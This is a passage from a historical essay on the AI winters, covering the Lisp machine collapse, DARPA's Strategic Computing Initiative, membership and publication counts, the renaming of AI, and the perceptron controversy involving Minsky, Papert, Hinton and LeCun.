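The computers had a separate problem. American AI researchers mostly wrote in Lisp, a programming language John McCarthy invented in 1958. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., both offshoots of MIT, sold expensive workstations with excellent programming tools and processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. Texas Instruments and Xerox made competing machines.

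Designing a processor costs about the same whether the maker sells a thousand or a million. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to engineers in many fields and could spread that cost widely, while Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories. By 1987 the workstations were both cheaper and more powerful, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machine Inc. went bankrupt that year. Even DARPA had misjudged the change, buying Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to workstations.

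Large customers were also moving away from Lisp. General Motors, a major investor in the expert-system company Teknowledge, insisted that the firm write its programs in C, which ordinary corporate programmers used. This part of the crash is poor evidence about what AI could do, since a company that gave up its Lisp machine could run much the same expert system on a Sun workstation.

Senator traces the four most prominent software companies, which survived the collapse as much smaller businesses than their founders had planned. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge stopped operating some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp lasted until it sold its assets in 2019. Teknowledge had merged with another company in 1989, and the combined firm was delisted in 1993 because hardly anyone was trading its shares. Most of the less prominent start-ups had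 failed by then.

### The Fifth Generation and the American response

Japan's Fifth Generation project did more than any laboratory result to bring governments into the boom. The Japanese government spent about $400 million on it from 1982 to 1992, hoping to build computers that could reason and that people could address in ordinary language.

Feigenbaum led the campaign to present this as a threat to the United States. He warned that Japan would take over computing as it had taken over televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He was a leading authority on expert systems but also had a financial interest in them, having co-founded three companies in the business.

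Britain quickly responded with the Alvey programme, and European countries with a joint programme called ESPRIT. In the United States, an industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, backed Doug Lenat's Cyc, a project to make expert systems less brittle by giving a program common sense. Lenat estimated that writing down the necessary knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Building a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible. The project moved to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules.

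Roland and Shiman judge that Japan's Fifth Generation project improved the country's computing infrastructure but did not carry it past the United States, whose lead in AI and software grew over the decade. Some American veterans thought the Japanese had been on the wrong track from the beginning. If so, the fear of Japanese competition that had increased public funding was mistaken, and it was unlikely to sustain that increase for long.

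### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The agency spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years. The decision mattered greatly to AI research, which, as the National Research Council noted in *Funding a Revolution* (1999), had grown largely on public money.

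Roland and Shiman's history is the fullest account of what followed. DARPA commissioned it, then withdrew funding before it was finished. The historians never had full access to the agency's files and found many of their best documents in the garages and attics of former employees. Their account therefore has gaps, but it is hardly an official defence of the agency.

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, pictured it as a pyramid. Better microchips would allow new kinds of computer, which would run better AI software, which would produce machine intelligence at the top. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted specific machines he could show Congress. The plan promised both. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, lists what was meant to attract each service: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, software to help the Navy manage battles, and self-driving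 vehicles for the Army.

The applications ran into trouble because work on them began at the same time as work on the technology they needed. DARPA hoped for a general-purpose expert system that all three applications could share. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second, while DARPA wanted 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. It gave the job to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which Feigenbaum had helped to start. Each produced useful pieces, such as ways of reasoning about alternative situations, but neither could combine them in one program that worked for everybody, so the teams building the applications had to write their own software.

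The same thing happened with the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck that the aerospace company Martin Marietta built near Denver. Universities were supposed to supply its vision software. But Martin Marietta had to give public demonstrations on fixed dates, and its engineers had little time for untested ideas, so they relied on what already worked.

The vehicle nonetheless improved. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, avoiding gullies and bushes. In its November demonstration it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, four more than the target, and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The next day a review panel met in Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones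 and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them wanted to use it.

The first phase of the vehicle project had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would have needed another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for such a machine, and one officer complained that it was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. Drew McDermott's worst case in 1984 had been that the vehicles would "fail to roll". This vehicle drove better than its contract required, but DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

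### Jack Schwartz and the cuts

By then Strategic Computing had been through one budget crisis. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Because he exempted his missile-defence programme, the rest of the Defense Department took larger cuts. Between January and July 1986 the combined budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

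Strategic Computing cut AI less than new computer designs that year. Money for new designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered to $22.9 million the year after. The cuts that hurt AI in particular came later, from someone who had thought about the field and had a low opinion of it.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. In an encyclopedia article that year, which Roland and Shiman quote at length, he had written that AI had not demonstrated "any unifying principles of self organization". He thought expert systems worked because their builders had narrowed the goal and programmed cleverly. On this view, success in one subject gave no reason to expect it in another, and a general-purpose expert system was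 a mistake from the start.

Schwartz told the historians in interviews how he had applied this as an official. He believed that machine intelligence was possible in principle, but that computers were still too slow, the known methods did not extend to larger problems, and more money would not supply the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would fail "no matter how many galley slaves you put on the galley". An IBM executive had told him that the company spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. DARPA's budget was tiny by comparison, so he wanted the agency to act like a surfer waiting for a good wave and put its money where progress was already fast.

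Some of the researchers Schwartz visited remembered this less fondly. Richard Fikes of IntelliCorp described contractors standing alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall, with fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding, and called it "Kafkaesque". At Carnegie Mellon, a team presented measurements of three years' progress in speech, navigation and language. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas". But Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

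DARPA's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. The agency had money for computing but was choosing to spend less of it on AI. Strategic Computing as a whole received $132 million in 1988, its highest annual funding.

Schwartz preferred parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. He had designed such a machine, which may have influenced his judgement. DARPA moved the parallel-computing work into a new high-performance computing programme, intended mainly for scientific calculation. DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and the name disappeared from its budget in 1993. Nobody gave Congress a formal account of what had happened to the work on machine intelligence.

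None of this looks much like stigma. Schwartz may have been wrong about Carnegie Mellon's progress, but he gave technical reasons and judged particular work rather than treating everything called AI alike. He raised the budgets for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, and he began to fund work on neural networks, which the original programme had neglected. His superior Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, pressed him for deeper cuts, but later restored much of the 1991 budget for basic AI research after one of the AI managers persistently argued for it.

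### What survived

Speech recognition did best. In January 1986 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it managed 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, although it took ten times as long as the speaker. By the end of the programme, systems had met the goal of 10,000 words and were moving into military and commercial use.

These systems got much of their knowledge from data. They used hidden Markov models, a statistical method, to estimate which speech sound had probably produced a given signal. They also counted which words tend to occur together, so a program would choose "right" over "write" after "turn". Specialists did not have to supply a rule for each case, so the designers avoided some of the work that was overwhelming the owners of expert systems.

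Work on Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Navlab, also continued after the programme ended. The first Navlab was a van that carried computers and graduate students and moved at ten centimetres a second. A successor, built on an Army utility vehicle and steered with the help of neural networks, reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. By 1995 there were five Navlabs, and the Defense Department had started new robotic-vehicle projects with the Army's full support.

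Some expert systems with one customer and one job also survived. The Navy used one to track the readiness of its Pacific ships, and by 1987 it could do in 90 minutes work that took the staff about fifteen hours. DART, a logistics program, helped with the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers said it had repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during Strategic Computing. That claim is hard to check, but it conflicts with the view that the technology had failed.

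### Overselling, technical limits and politics

Overselling was widespread and is the most popular explanation for the collapse, but it does not explain which projects failed. Roland and Shiman suspect that Strategic Computing was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", since Congress does not grant $1 billion without large promises. In 1983 DARPA made ambitious promises about both speech and vision, but only the speech researchers kept theirs. The vision researchers could not write software that reliably interpreted camera images, even with much faster computers.

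Technical limits account for that difference and for the failure of the general-purpose expert system. They also fit the commercial records, because XCON's upkeep resulted from how rule-based programs work. More modest sales claims would have disappointed fewer people, but XCON's 6,200 rules would have been just as hard to maintain.

The deficit cuts of 1986 explain less of the collapse than their timing suggests. They slowed the whole programme, and some insiders blamed them for its failure to achieve more. But they fell mainly on computer design, the part of the programme that DARPA later chose to expand.

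James Hendler argued in 2008 that the winter had several coinciding causes. As *NLP Meets the World* summarises his account, one was the American funding cuts of the 1970s, which took five to ten years to have their full effect because existing projects first ran their course. AI researchers then "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress. At the same time, computers became so cheap that they upset the established order in research.

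DARPA's spending on AI roughly tripled when Strategic Computing began, so the delayed effect of the earlier cuts is the hardest of these explanations to accept as stated. The cuts could plausibly have contributed, however, by leaving the field with too few trained people when the new money arrived. Roland and Shiman note that federal support for mathematics and computer science did not return to its 1967 level until 1983, and one observer said DARPA's manager for AI risked having more money than scientists. Companies were bidding for the same people, which raised the cost of every expert system and made upkeep harder to afford.

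Falling hardware prices ruined the Lisp machine makers but helped anyone who wanted to run an AI program. Senator describes how database companies such as Oracle built rule-processing, a successful AI technique, into their own products, where it became an ordinary feature that customers no longer bought as AI.

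## Counts of members, conference attendance and publications

DARPA's budgets and the companies' accounts show what a few large sponsors and customers spent on AI, but not how many people worked on it, studied it or wrote about it. Thomas Haigh looked for those numbers and concluded that the second winter was real but the first never happened.

### SIGART in the 1970s

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists. He notes in Communications of the ACM that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report. That was about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the first winter, it had 3,500.

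Membership therefore grew by a factor of 2.82 in about five years, an average of 23 percent a year (the fifth root of 2.82 is 1.23). The table gives the same calculation for other groups.

| Group | Change | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| SIGART members, 1969–1973 | about doubled | 19% |
| SIGART members, 1973–1978 | 1,241 to 3,500 | 23% |
| All ACM members, 1969–1978 | up by less than 50% | under 5% |
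| US bachelor's degrees in computer science, 1971–1981 | 2,388 to 15,121 | 20% |

By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. In 1969 the share was at most about one in forty.

The comparison with the ACM somewhat overstates AI's growth relative to computing, because the ACM's own growth was levelling off while computing was expanding very fast. Measured against the degree figures from a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, AI did little more than keep its place within computing. Still, the AI community was growing by a fifth every year, which is far from a winter.

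SIGART membership is a loose measure of AI research. SIGART's bulletin divided American AI research into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. People in the last group could join without doing any AI research, and researchers at a laboratory that lost a contract could all remain members. SIGART was part of an American society, so its growth is weak evidence about Britain, the target of Lighthill's report.

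Haigh's other source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of printed text. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in the usual histories, which treat the mid-1960s as a golden age and the late 1970s as a winter. But the phrase's frequency measures attention, which may be hostile. Several books of the period attacked AI researchers' promises, and they added to the count just as textbooks would.

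Haigh calls this a first step. He suspects the wider measures he proposes would also show a field steadily becoming a profession, but he doesn't have that data for the 1970s.

### Three laboratories and the memory of a winter

The cuts of the 1970s could still have been severe, because most of the money had gone to a few institutions. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites James Fleck's finding that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received 75 percent of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research from 1964 to 1974. If those three had lost half their funding, the two agencies' total spending would have fallen by 37.5 percent, and funding for everyone else would have had to grow to two and a half times its size to make up the difference.

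Haigh thinks people remember a winter because the laboratories that lost the most also produced the field's speakers and memoirists. There is good evidence that this group dominated the field. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1977, but six of the nine invited papers came from Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of them. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and their eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The best-known histories by insiders are also organised around changes in government funding.

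It is less clear that these people remembered the 1970s as a winter. Nils Nilsson worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which lost its ARPA money for robotics, and later wrote one of those histories. Yet he recalled the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes". Donald Michie did remember a disaster, but he was writing about Britain and his own laboratory.

Haigh's second explanation, given in a footnote, is that the idea of a winter from 1974 to 1980 seems to come more from online summaries, including Wikipedia's, than from scholarly history. This explanation fits Nilsson's case better. People who already called the collapse of the late 1980s "the AI winter" could have looked back at what happened to the elite laboratories, found ALPAC, Lighthill and the DARPA cuts, and grouped them as an earlier winter.

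An American computer scientist who trained in the 1970s would have seen more AI textbooks and more colleagues interested in AI as the decade went on. Any later distrust of AI is therefore unlikely to come from memories of a general collapse in those years.

### The slump after 1986

In the boom that followed, the 1986 conference of the AAAI, the American AI association, received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984, and accepted 187 (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, 1986). Buchanan (2005), the association's former secretary-treasurer, recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the expert-systems boom also filled the trade shows held alongside the conferences, and that these shows brought the association substantial income.

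Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked that year. It then dropped sharply and bottomed out around 1999, Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. Attendance didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, about a quarter of a century after the peak. No measure from the 1970s shows a similar pattern.

Some of the people who stopped coming were presumably exhibitors and buyers, so the number of researchers probably fell by less than attendance did. Attendance during the recovery is also hard to compare with the peak. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s its members were attending about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Anyone who went to three of them is counted three times in the total.

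AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) gives a total attendance of 27,396 at six large conferences in 2018, after average growth of 21 percent a year since 2011. SIGART's membership had grown at about the same rate during the supposed first winter, though from a far smaller base.

By 2010, the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its 1980s peak, and its use was still declining. Use of "expert system", which had briefly been just as common, dropped even faster.

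A count like this can't separate people who stopped doing AI research from those who stopped calling it AI. IBM's speech recognition group, for example, trained statistical models on huge amounts of text and never thought of this as AI, although ARPA had classed its own 1970s speech programme as AI. Cardon and his colleagues had the same problem with scientific papers. Their search for "artificial intelligence" found 27,656 publications, while a search for the technical vocabulary of symbolic AI found 65,522. The fall in use of the term is therefore better evidence that the label had lost its appeal than that research had stopped.

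The Turing Award is a poor guide to the AI winters. Four AI researchers won it in its first ten years, the last of them in 1975, but the next award for AI came in 1994. That eighteen-year gap includes the whole expert-systems boom, and it is longer than the sixteen-year gap from 1995 to 2010, which could be mistaken for an effect of the second winter. The 1994 award went to Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, and to Raj Reddy for speech recognition, well after the market for expert systems had collapsed.

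Award committees recognize research many years after it is done. Judea Pearl's award in 2011, which ended the second gap, was for work on reasoning under uncertainty that he had collected in a 1988 book. Much of the gap may therefore reflect this delay rather than a low opinion of AI.

### Where AI kept growing

The winter hardly affected university teaching. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, listed AI as one advanced option among 22 courses. The 1991 version, which appeared when the expert-systems business was already collapsing, made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover, though for only nine lecture hours. Departments could ignore these recommendations, but Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other fields in large numbers.

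Grant money became scarce, which reduced the openings for doctoral students and postdocs. Counts of courses and professors don't show this loss. If the winter did put people off AI, it would have done so mainly at the start of their careers.

The winter was also not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications both rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh gives this as a caveat to his own figures, which come from English-language books and American societies. Histories in English have treated AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American project, and scientists in Seoul or Tokyo may not have experienced the same collapse.

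Some branches of AI boomed during the slump. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* reports that a Google Scholar search for "software agents", programs that act on a user's behalf, returned 463 results for 1990–94 and 15,700 for 2000–04. Yet the sixteen published charts of AI history that the paper reviews generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentions software agents.

Neither side of that comparison is very reliable. Google Scholar's results include duplicates and papers that use a phrase only in passing, as the paper warns, and academic publishing grew over the period. Still, a 34-fold increase in ten years is too large for general growth to explain. The charts are weaker evidence, because they were drawn from somebody's impression of how warm or cold the field was. The paper's common scale also gives every chart a deepest winter, however mild the slump its author drew.

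### Neural networks and symbolic AI

Cardon and his colleagues asked which of the two main approaches to AI, symbolic or neural network, had more influence at different times. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, for technical terms from each approach. The symbolic terms included "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", a programming language based on logic. The search for neural network terms, such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", returned 106,278 publications. They compared how many publications in each group were cited over time, adjusting for the size of the whole database.

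They also mapped the hundred authors most cited in papers that mention artificial intelligence, linking those regularly cited together. A clustering algorithm split the map in two, along the same division that appeared in the search terms. Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Allen Newell fell on one side, and neural network researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun on the other.

Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again from the mid-1990s. Symbolic AI therefore kept its lead through the cuts of the 1970s. It lost that lead around the time of the second winter, after attracting most of the money and publicity in the 1980s.

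This comparison of two approaches can't show whether AI as a whole was growing, though. If citations to symbolic work had halved, neural networks would have appeared twice as influential without anyone citing them more. The search terms also cause problems. "Minimax" is a method for choosing moves in games, but statisticians use the word for something else. Neither list includes hidden Markov models or Bayesian networks, the statistical methods that were transforming speech recognition and automated reasoning in those years, so the comparison leaves out much of what AI researchers turned to during the winter.

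Researchers could publish on neural networks during the second winter without depending on the AI conferences. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) calculated the share of AI-related papers in each neuroscience journal over time and found that *Network: Computation in Neural Systems* and *Neural Network World* kept publishing AI work throughout that winter. Journals with those titles would naturally have a high share, so the finding is only weak evidence of how much research was being done.

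The most recent of these studies, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), finds that citations in five branches of AI grew slowly at first, began to accelerate after 2013 and rose especially fast after 2015. It suggests that the slow start may reflect AI's lack of recognition among academics, which would fit the stigma story. A simpler explanation for the timing is that in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other entry in a major image recognition competition by a wide margin. If citations took off soon afterwards, researchers responded quickly once they had a result they could check.

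## Researchers' own accounts of stigma and renaming

The term "artificial intelligence" became much rarer in print after the 1980s, and people who worked in or near the field have explained why they stopped using it. Many thought the name had become a liability. Others objected to it for reasons unrelated to the winters. Neural network researchers had a separate problem, because AI researchers themselves had dismissed their approach.

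### Avoiding the name

In the 1980s people called almost anything that automated a complex process with written rules an expert system. In the 1990s the industry sold the same basic idea as "business logic", Thomas Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. Development groups inside companies could no longer expect an association with AI to bring them resources or respect, and some carried on under other names. Because the method hardly changed, this is better evidence than most cases of renaming that the label had a bad reputation, although the new term also suited a fashion for spreading a company's software across several computers.

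Programmers remembered the change as abrupt. *AI By Any Other Name* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 2005) described funding once so plentiful that one company, Lucid, raised $25 million to implement a version of the Lisp language. After the crash, it said, "the best way to kill a product" was to give it an AI name.

The most-cited press reports date from the same years. In October 2005 John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". That fear had begun to lift by the time he wrote. Five robot vehicles had just driven a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert, and researchers were talking of an "A.I. spring". *Re: Any progress towards AI at all?* (BillK, 2005), a mailing-list post that reproduces much of the article, includes John McCarthy's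 comment that the interest of journalists and investors had fluctuated wildly, while AI research had "continued all along" with government support, especially from DARPA.

In a June 2007 *Economist* article on speech recognition, Alex Castro, who had founded a speech company, spoke of "a history of disappointment and failed expectations" (quoted in Nova, 2007, *Snippets from The Economist on tech failures*). The magazine added that the term "voice recognition" put investors off because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that had not lived up to their promises. Another businessman in the article blamed the bad reputation on the first speech systems that companies deployed, which he said "were pretty bad". People who had struggled with an automated telephone line had reason to distrust the next one, even if they knew nothing about DARPA's budget.

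ArnoldIT's July 2008 blog post, *Artificial Intelligence: Once Again Safe to Use the Term*, is one of the few first-person accounts from the period. Its author had for years written "smart software", "computational intelligence" or "machine intelligence" instead of "AI", but now felt able to use the term again "without fear of backlash". The author credited an article on the technology site Silicon.com, based partly on an interview with the head of AI at Southampton University. The post's tone is joking, but its date is useful because it is four years before the image recognition result that set off the deep learning boom.

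All these accounts describe the label as bad for business between about 1990 and 2005, but they contain much less about whether scientists dismissed good results because of it. The Economist's *2001* (2001) comes closer to addressing this, reporting that AI research had become "famous not for success, but for failure" and that scientists seemed to think machine intelligence would never match our own. But it gave technical reasons and didn't mention a loss of funding. Stanford's robot Shakey had been unable to keep track of where it was, neural networks had learned to recognise words and faces but nothing broader, and nobody knew how to write software as complex as the brain's wiring.

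### Other reasons for a new name

Douglas Hofstadter, a prominent researcher who studies how people make analogies, gave up the label "artificial intelligence" during the boom, while it was still attracting investors. *16.408 a slippery slope* (McCarty, 2003) quotes a 1995 book in which Hofstadter recalled embracing the term in the 1970s because it suggested a search for the deepest secrets of the mind. In the early 1980s it began to suggest commercial applications and expert systems, and then "meaningless buzzwords and empty hype". He switched to "cognitive science", which sounded like pure science.

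Some people had never liked the name "artificial intelligence". *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* recalls that guests at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting disagreed about what to call the field, and lists "cybernetics" and "automata studies" among the alternatives. In *Artificial intelligence: arrogance or ignorance?*, Neville Holmes (2003) wanted to rename the field "algoristics" because he thought it consisted of "nifty programming" and had little to do with natural intelligence. British officials also avoided the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1980s.

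Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) reported that researchers had gradually abandoned "AI" since the late 1980s in favour of narrower terms such as "neural networks", "agent technology" and "case-based reasoning". It also described the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a problem as AI once a computer can solve it. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". By 2002 nine of the ten largest American credit-card companies were using neural networks to look for fraud, though few of their customers would have called this AI.

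The AI effect could have given the field a reputation for failure even without the winters. If people credit every working product to ordinary computing, only the things that don't work yet are still called AI.

"Machine learning" and "pattern recognition" are harder to classify because both terms were in use long before the second winter. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh cites, argues that many researchers already identified with these subjects in the 1950s and 1960s, and that pattern recognition was always a largely separate community, much of it in engineering schools. Many of its members had never used the AI label, so they had no need to drop it.

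Michael Wooldridge encountered this separation in 2011 when, as chair of the main European AI conference, he invited machine learning specialists to join the programme committee and found that few were interested. Haigh, who tells the story in Communications of the ACM, writes that neural network researchers in particular kept their distance because the winter had stigmatised the name AI and because believers in symbolic AI still dominated the AI societies. The specialists also had their own conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), which began in 1987 and grew much larger than the main American AI meeting during the 2010s. A researcher could decline Wooldridge's invitation simply because the best work was appearing elsewhere.

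### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks are the best-known example of a promising idea that scientists refused to take seriously, but they are also the hardest example to fit into an account of the AI winters.

Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, built in the late 1950s with military money, was an early neural network for recognising images. It had a 400-pixel camera, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Each output unit multiplied the signals reaching it by their weights, added the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. Training adjusted the weights whenever the machine gave a wrong answer.

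Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed what such a machine could and could not learn. The usual example is "exclusive or", or XOR. A unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit then has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative.
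- With only the first input at 1, it must switch on, so *a* must be greater than *t*.
- With only the second input at 1, it must switch on, so *b* must be greater than *t*.
- With both inputs at 1, it must stay off, so *a* + *b* cannot be greater than *t*.

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t* and the last condition fails. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training can't find any.

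The book's theorems were more general than this. Rosenblatt's designs had fixed detectors between the picture and the adjustable weights, and a detector that covers both inputs makes XOR easy. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture a detector would need to cover. To tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots, which is XOR extended to many inputs, at least one detector has to cover every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the detectors have to cover more and more points as the picture grows. The perceptron had been attractive because it could combine many small, local observations into a judgement about the whole, but it could not do this for these problems.

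None of this rules out networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Two extra units are enough for XOR. The first switches on if at least one input is 1, and the second only if both are. A final unit that switches on when the first is on and the second is off gives the right answer for every input. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers added power. They suspected that the extension would prove "sterile", but presented this as an intuition that further research should test.

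Researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layers. When a network with one layer makes a mistake, the error shows directly which weights to change. With several layers, an early weight affects the answer through many paths, so it is hard to tell how much that weight contributed to the error. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in a 1986 article in *Nature*, solves this with calculus. It replaces the abrupt on-off threshold with a smooth curve, then works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

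### How the approach came to look refuted

Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist, wanted to know how a theorem about one kind of neural network came to be treated as a judgment on the whole approach. In the autumn of 1989 he travelled to the United States to interview participants in the dispute. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later.

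Olazaran found that researchers working on the problems had interpreted the results in several ways, and that the single "official" reading, that neural networks had reached a dead end, came from outside that group. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran attributed this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authorities. Once symbolic researchers controlled the money and the training of students, their interpretation became the accepted one. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history to suit the new situation.

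Triple Ampersand (2020) draws on Olazaran's work to distinguish this official history from the debate within the research area. It also repeats a common version of the official history, in which the book led to an AI winter and a decade and a half without AI research. Counts of members and textbooks from the 1970s contradict this version.

Olazaran's method weakens his explanation. He follows a school of sociology which holds that one side's technical superiority results from the closing of a controversy and so cannot cause it. Anyone who starts from this principle will always conclude that institutions and persuasion settled the matter, and can't test whether researchers abandoned neural networks mainly because the networks weren't working.

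There is good evidence that neural network research was already struggling before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described the results from networks that learned from scratch as "barely discernible" and preferred to build in what they already knew about thinking. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried to train networks with several layers, failed, and moved into signal processing. Hardware was also a problem. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* points out that early computers saved money by reusing one small arithmetic circuit, whereas a network built directly in hardware would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

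Researchers had sound reasons to leave neural networks in the 1960s, but weaker reasons to stay away after circumstances changed. Haigh found that by the time AI entered ordinary computer science teaching in the 1980s, its textbooks had dropped neural networks. Students of that period weren't told that there was any evidence to consider, so they couldn't weigh it for themselves.

The period when neural networks were out of favor doesn't match the AI winters, though. The field had rejected them before the funding cuts of the 1970s and still rejected them in the early 1980s, when companies were investing heavily in AI. It reconsidered them just as the expert-systems business was failing. Haigh thinks the second winter made AI more varied, because the loss of faith in the dominant methods left room for others. If so, that winter helped neural networks more than it hurt them.

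Disrepute could also fade quickly. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester University, helped to interview David Brée, the head of its AI group. Brée listed neural networks as the "most recent" of AI's few isolated successes, although computer scientists of the late 1970s had considered them old and discredited.

### Hinton and LeCun

Hinton began a doctorate at Edinburgh in the early 1970s under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who replied to the Lighthill report. Hinton said in later interviews that Longuet-Higgins had worked on neural networks but had just switched to symbolic AI, impressed by Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU. Longuet-Higgins kept urging him to switch too, and Hinton kept asking for another six months. After finishing, Hinton could not find a suitable post in Britain and went to California, where Rumelhart and other psychologists were interested in neural networks.

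Yann LeCun, who later led AI research at Meta, was a student in Paris in the 1980s. In a January 2026 interview, the *Financial Times* wrote in its own words that neural networks were then "practically a dead field and considered taboo by the scientific community" (quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, 2026). This matches the usual account of LeCun's career. He looked for the few people still working on the subject and found an ally in Hinton.

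The passage wrongly equates neural networks with AI research. In a comment on the post, J.W. Brewer objects that the subject can't have been so taboo if Bell Labs hired LeCun to work on it. Brewer took an undergraduate AI course in about 1986 and came away thinking that the field promised more than it delivered, but that "funders were still shoveling money at it".

The record supports Brewer. Bell Labs used data from the US Postal Service to train networks to read handwritten digits and designed special chips for them. The technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Carnegie Mellon, one of the three leading centres of American AI, employed Hinton in the 1980s. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Hinton left for Toronto partly in protest at computer scientists' involvement in President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Both men belonged to a small minority,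 but neither was an outcast.

Successful researchers also have a reason to remember hardship, because a discovery makes a better story if everyone opposed it. Interviewers ask Hinton and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, about their lonely years, but seldom talk to researchers who stuck just as stubbornly to ideas that led nowhere. This bias exaggerates the stigma. But the accounts also leave out the people whom stigma harmed most, such as a student who took Longuet-Higgins's kind of advice in 1975 and left the field. Their absence hides some of the stigma, and it is hard to say which bias is larger.

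Better evidence comes from a complaint that researchers published before their approach was widely accepted. In a 2003 paper on reading handwriting with neural networks, Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft wrote that the approach had been out of favour for about five years. They reported that the NIPS organisers had noticed in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers whose titles mentioned newer statistical methods, such as support vector machines, were more likely to be accepted.

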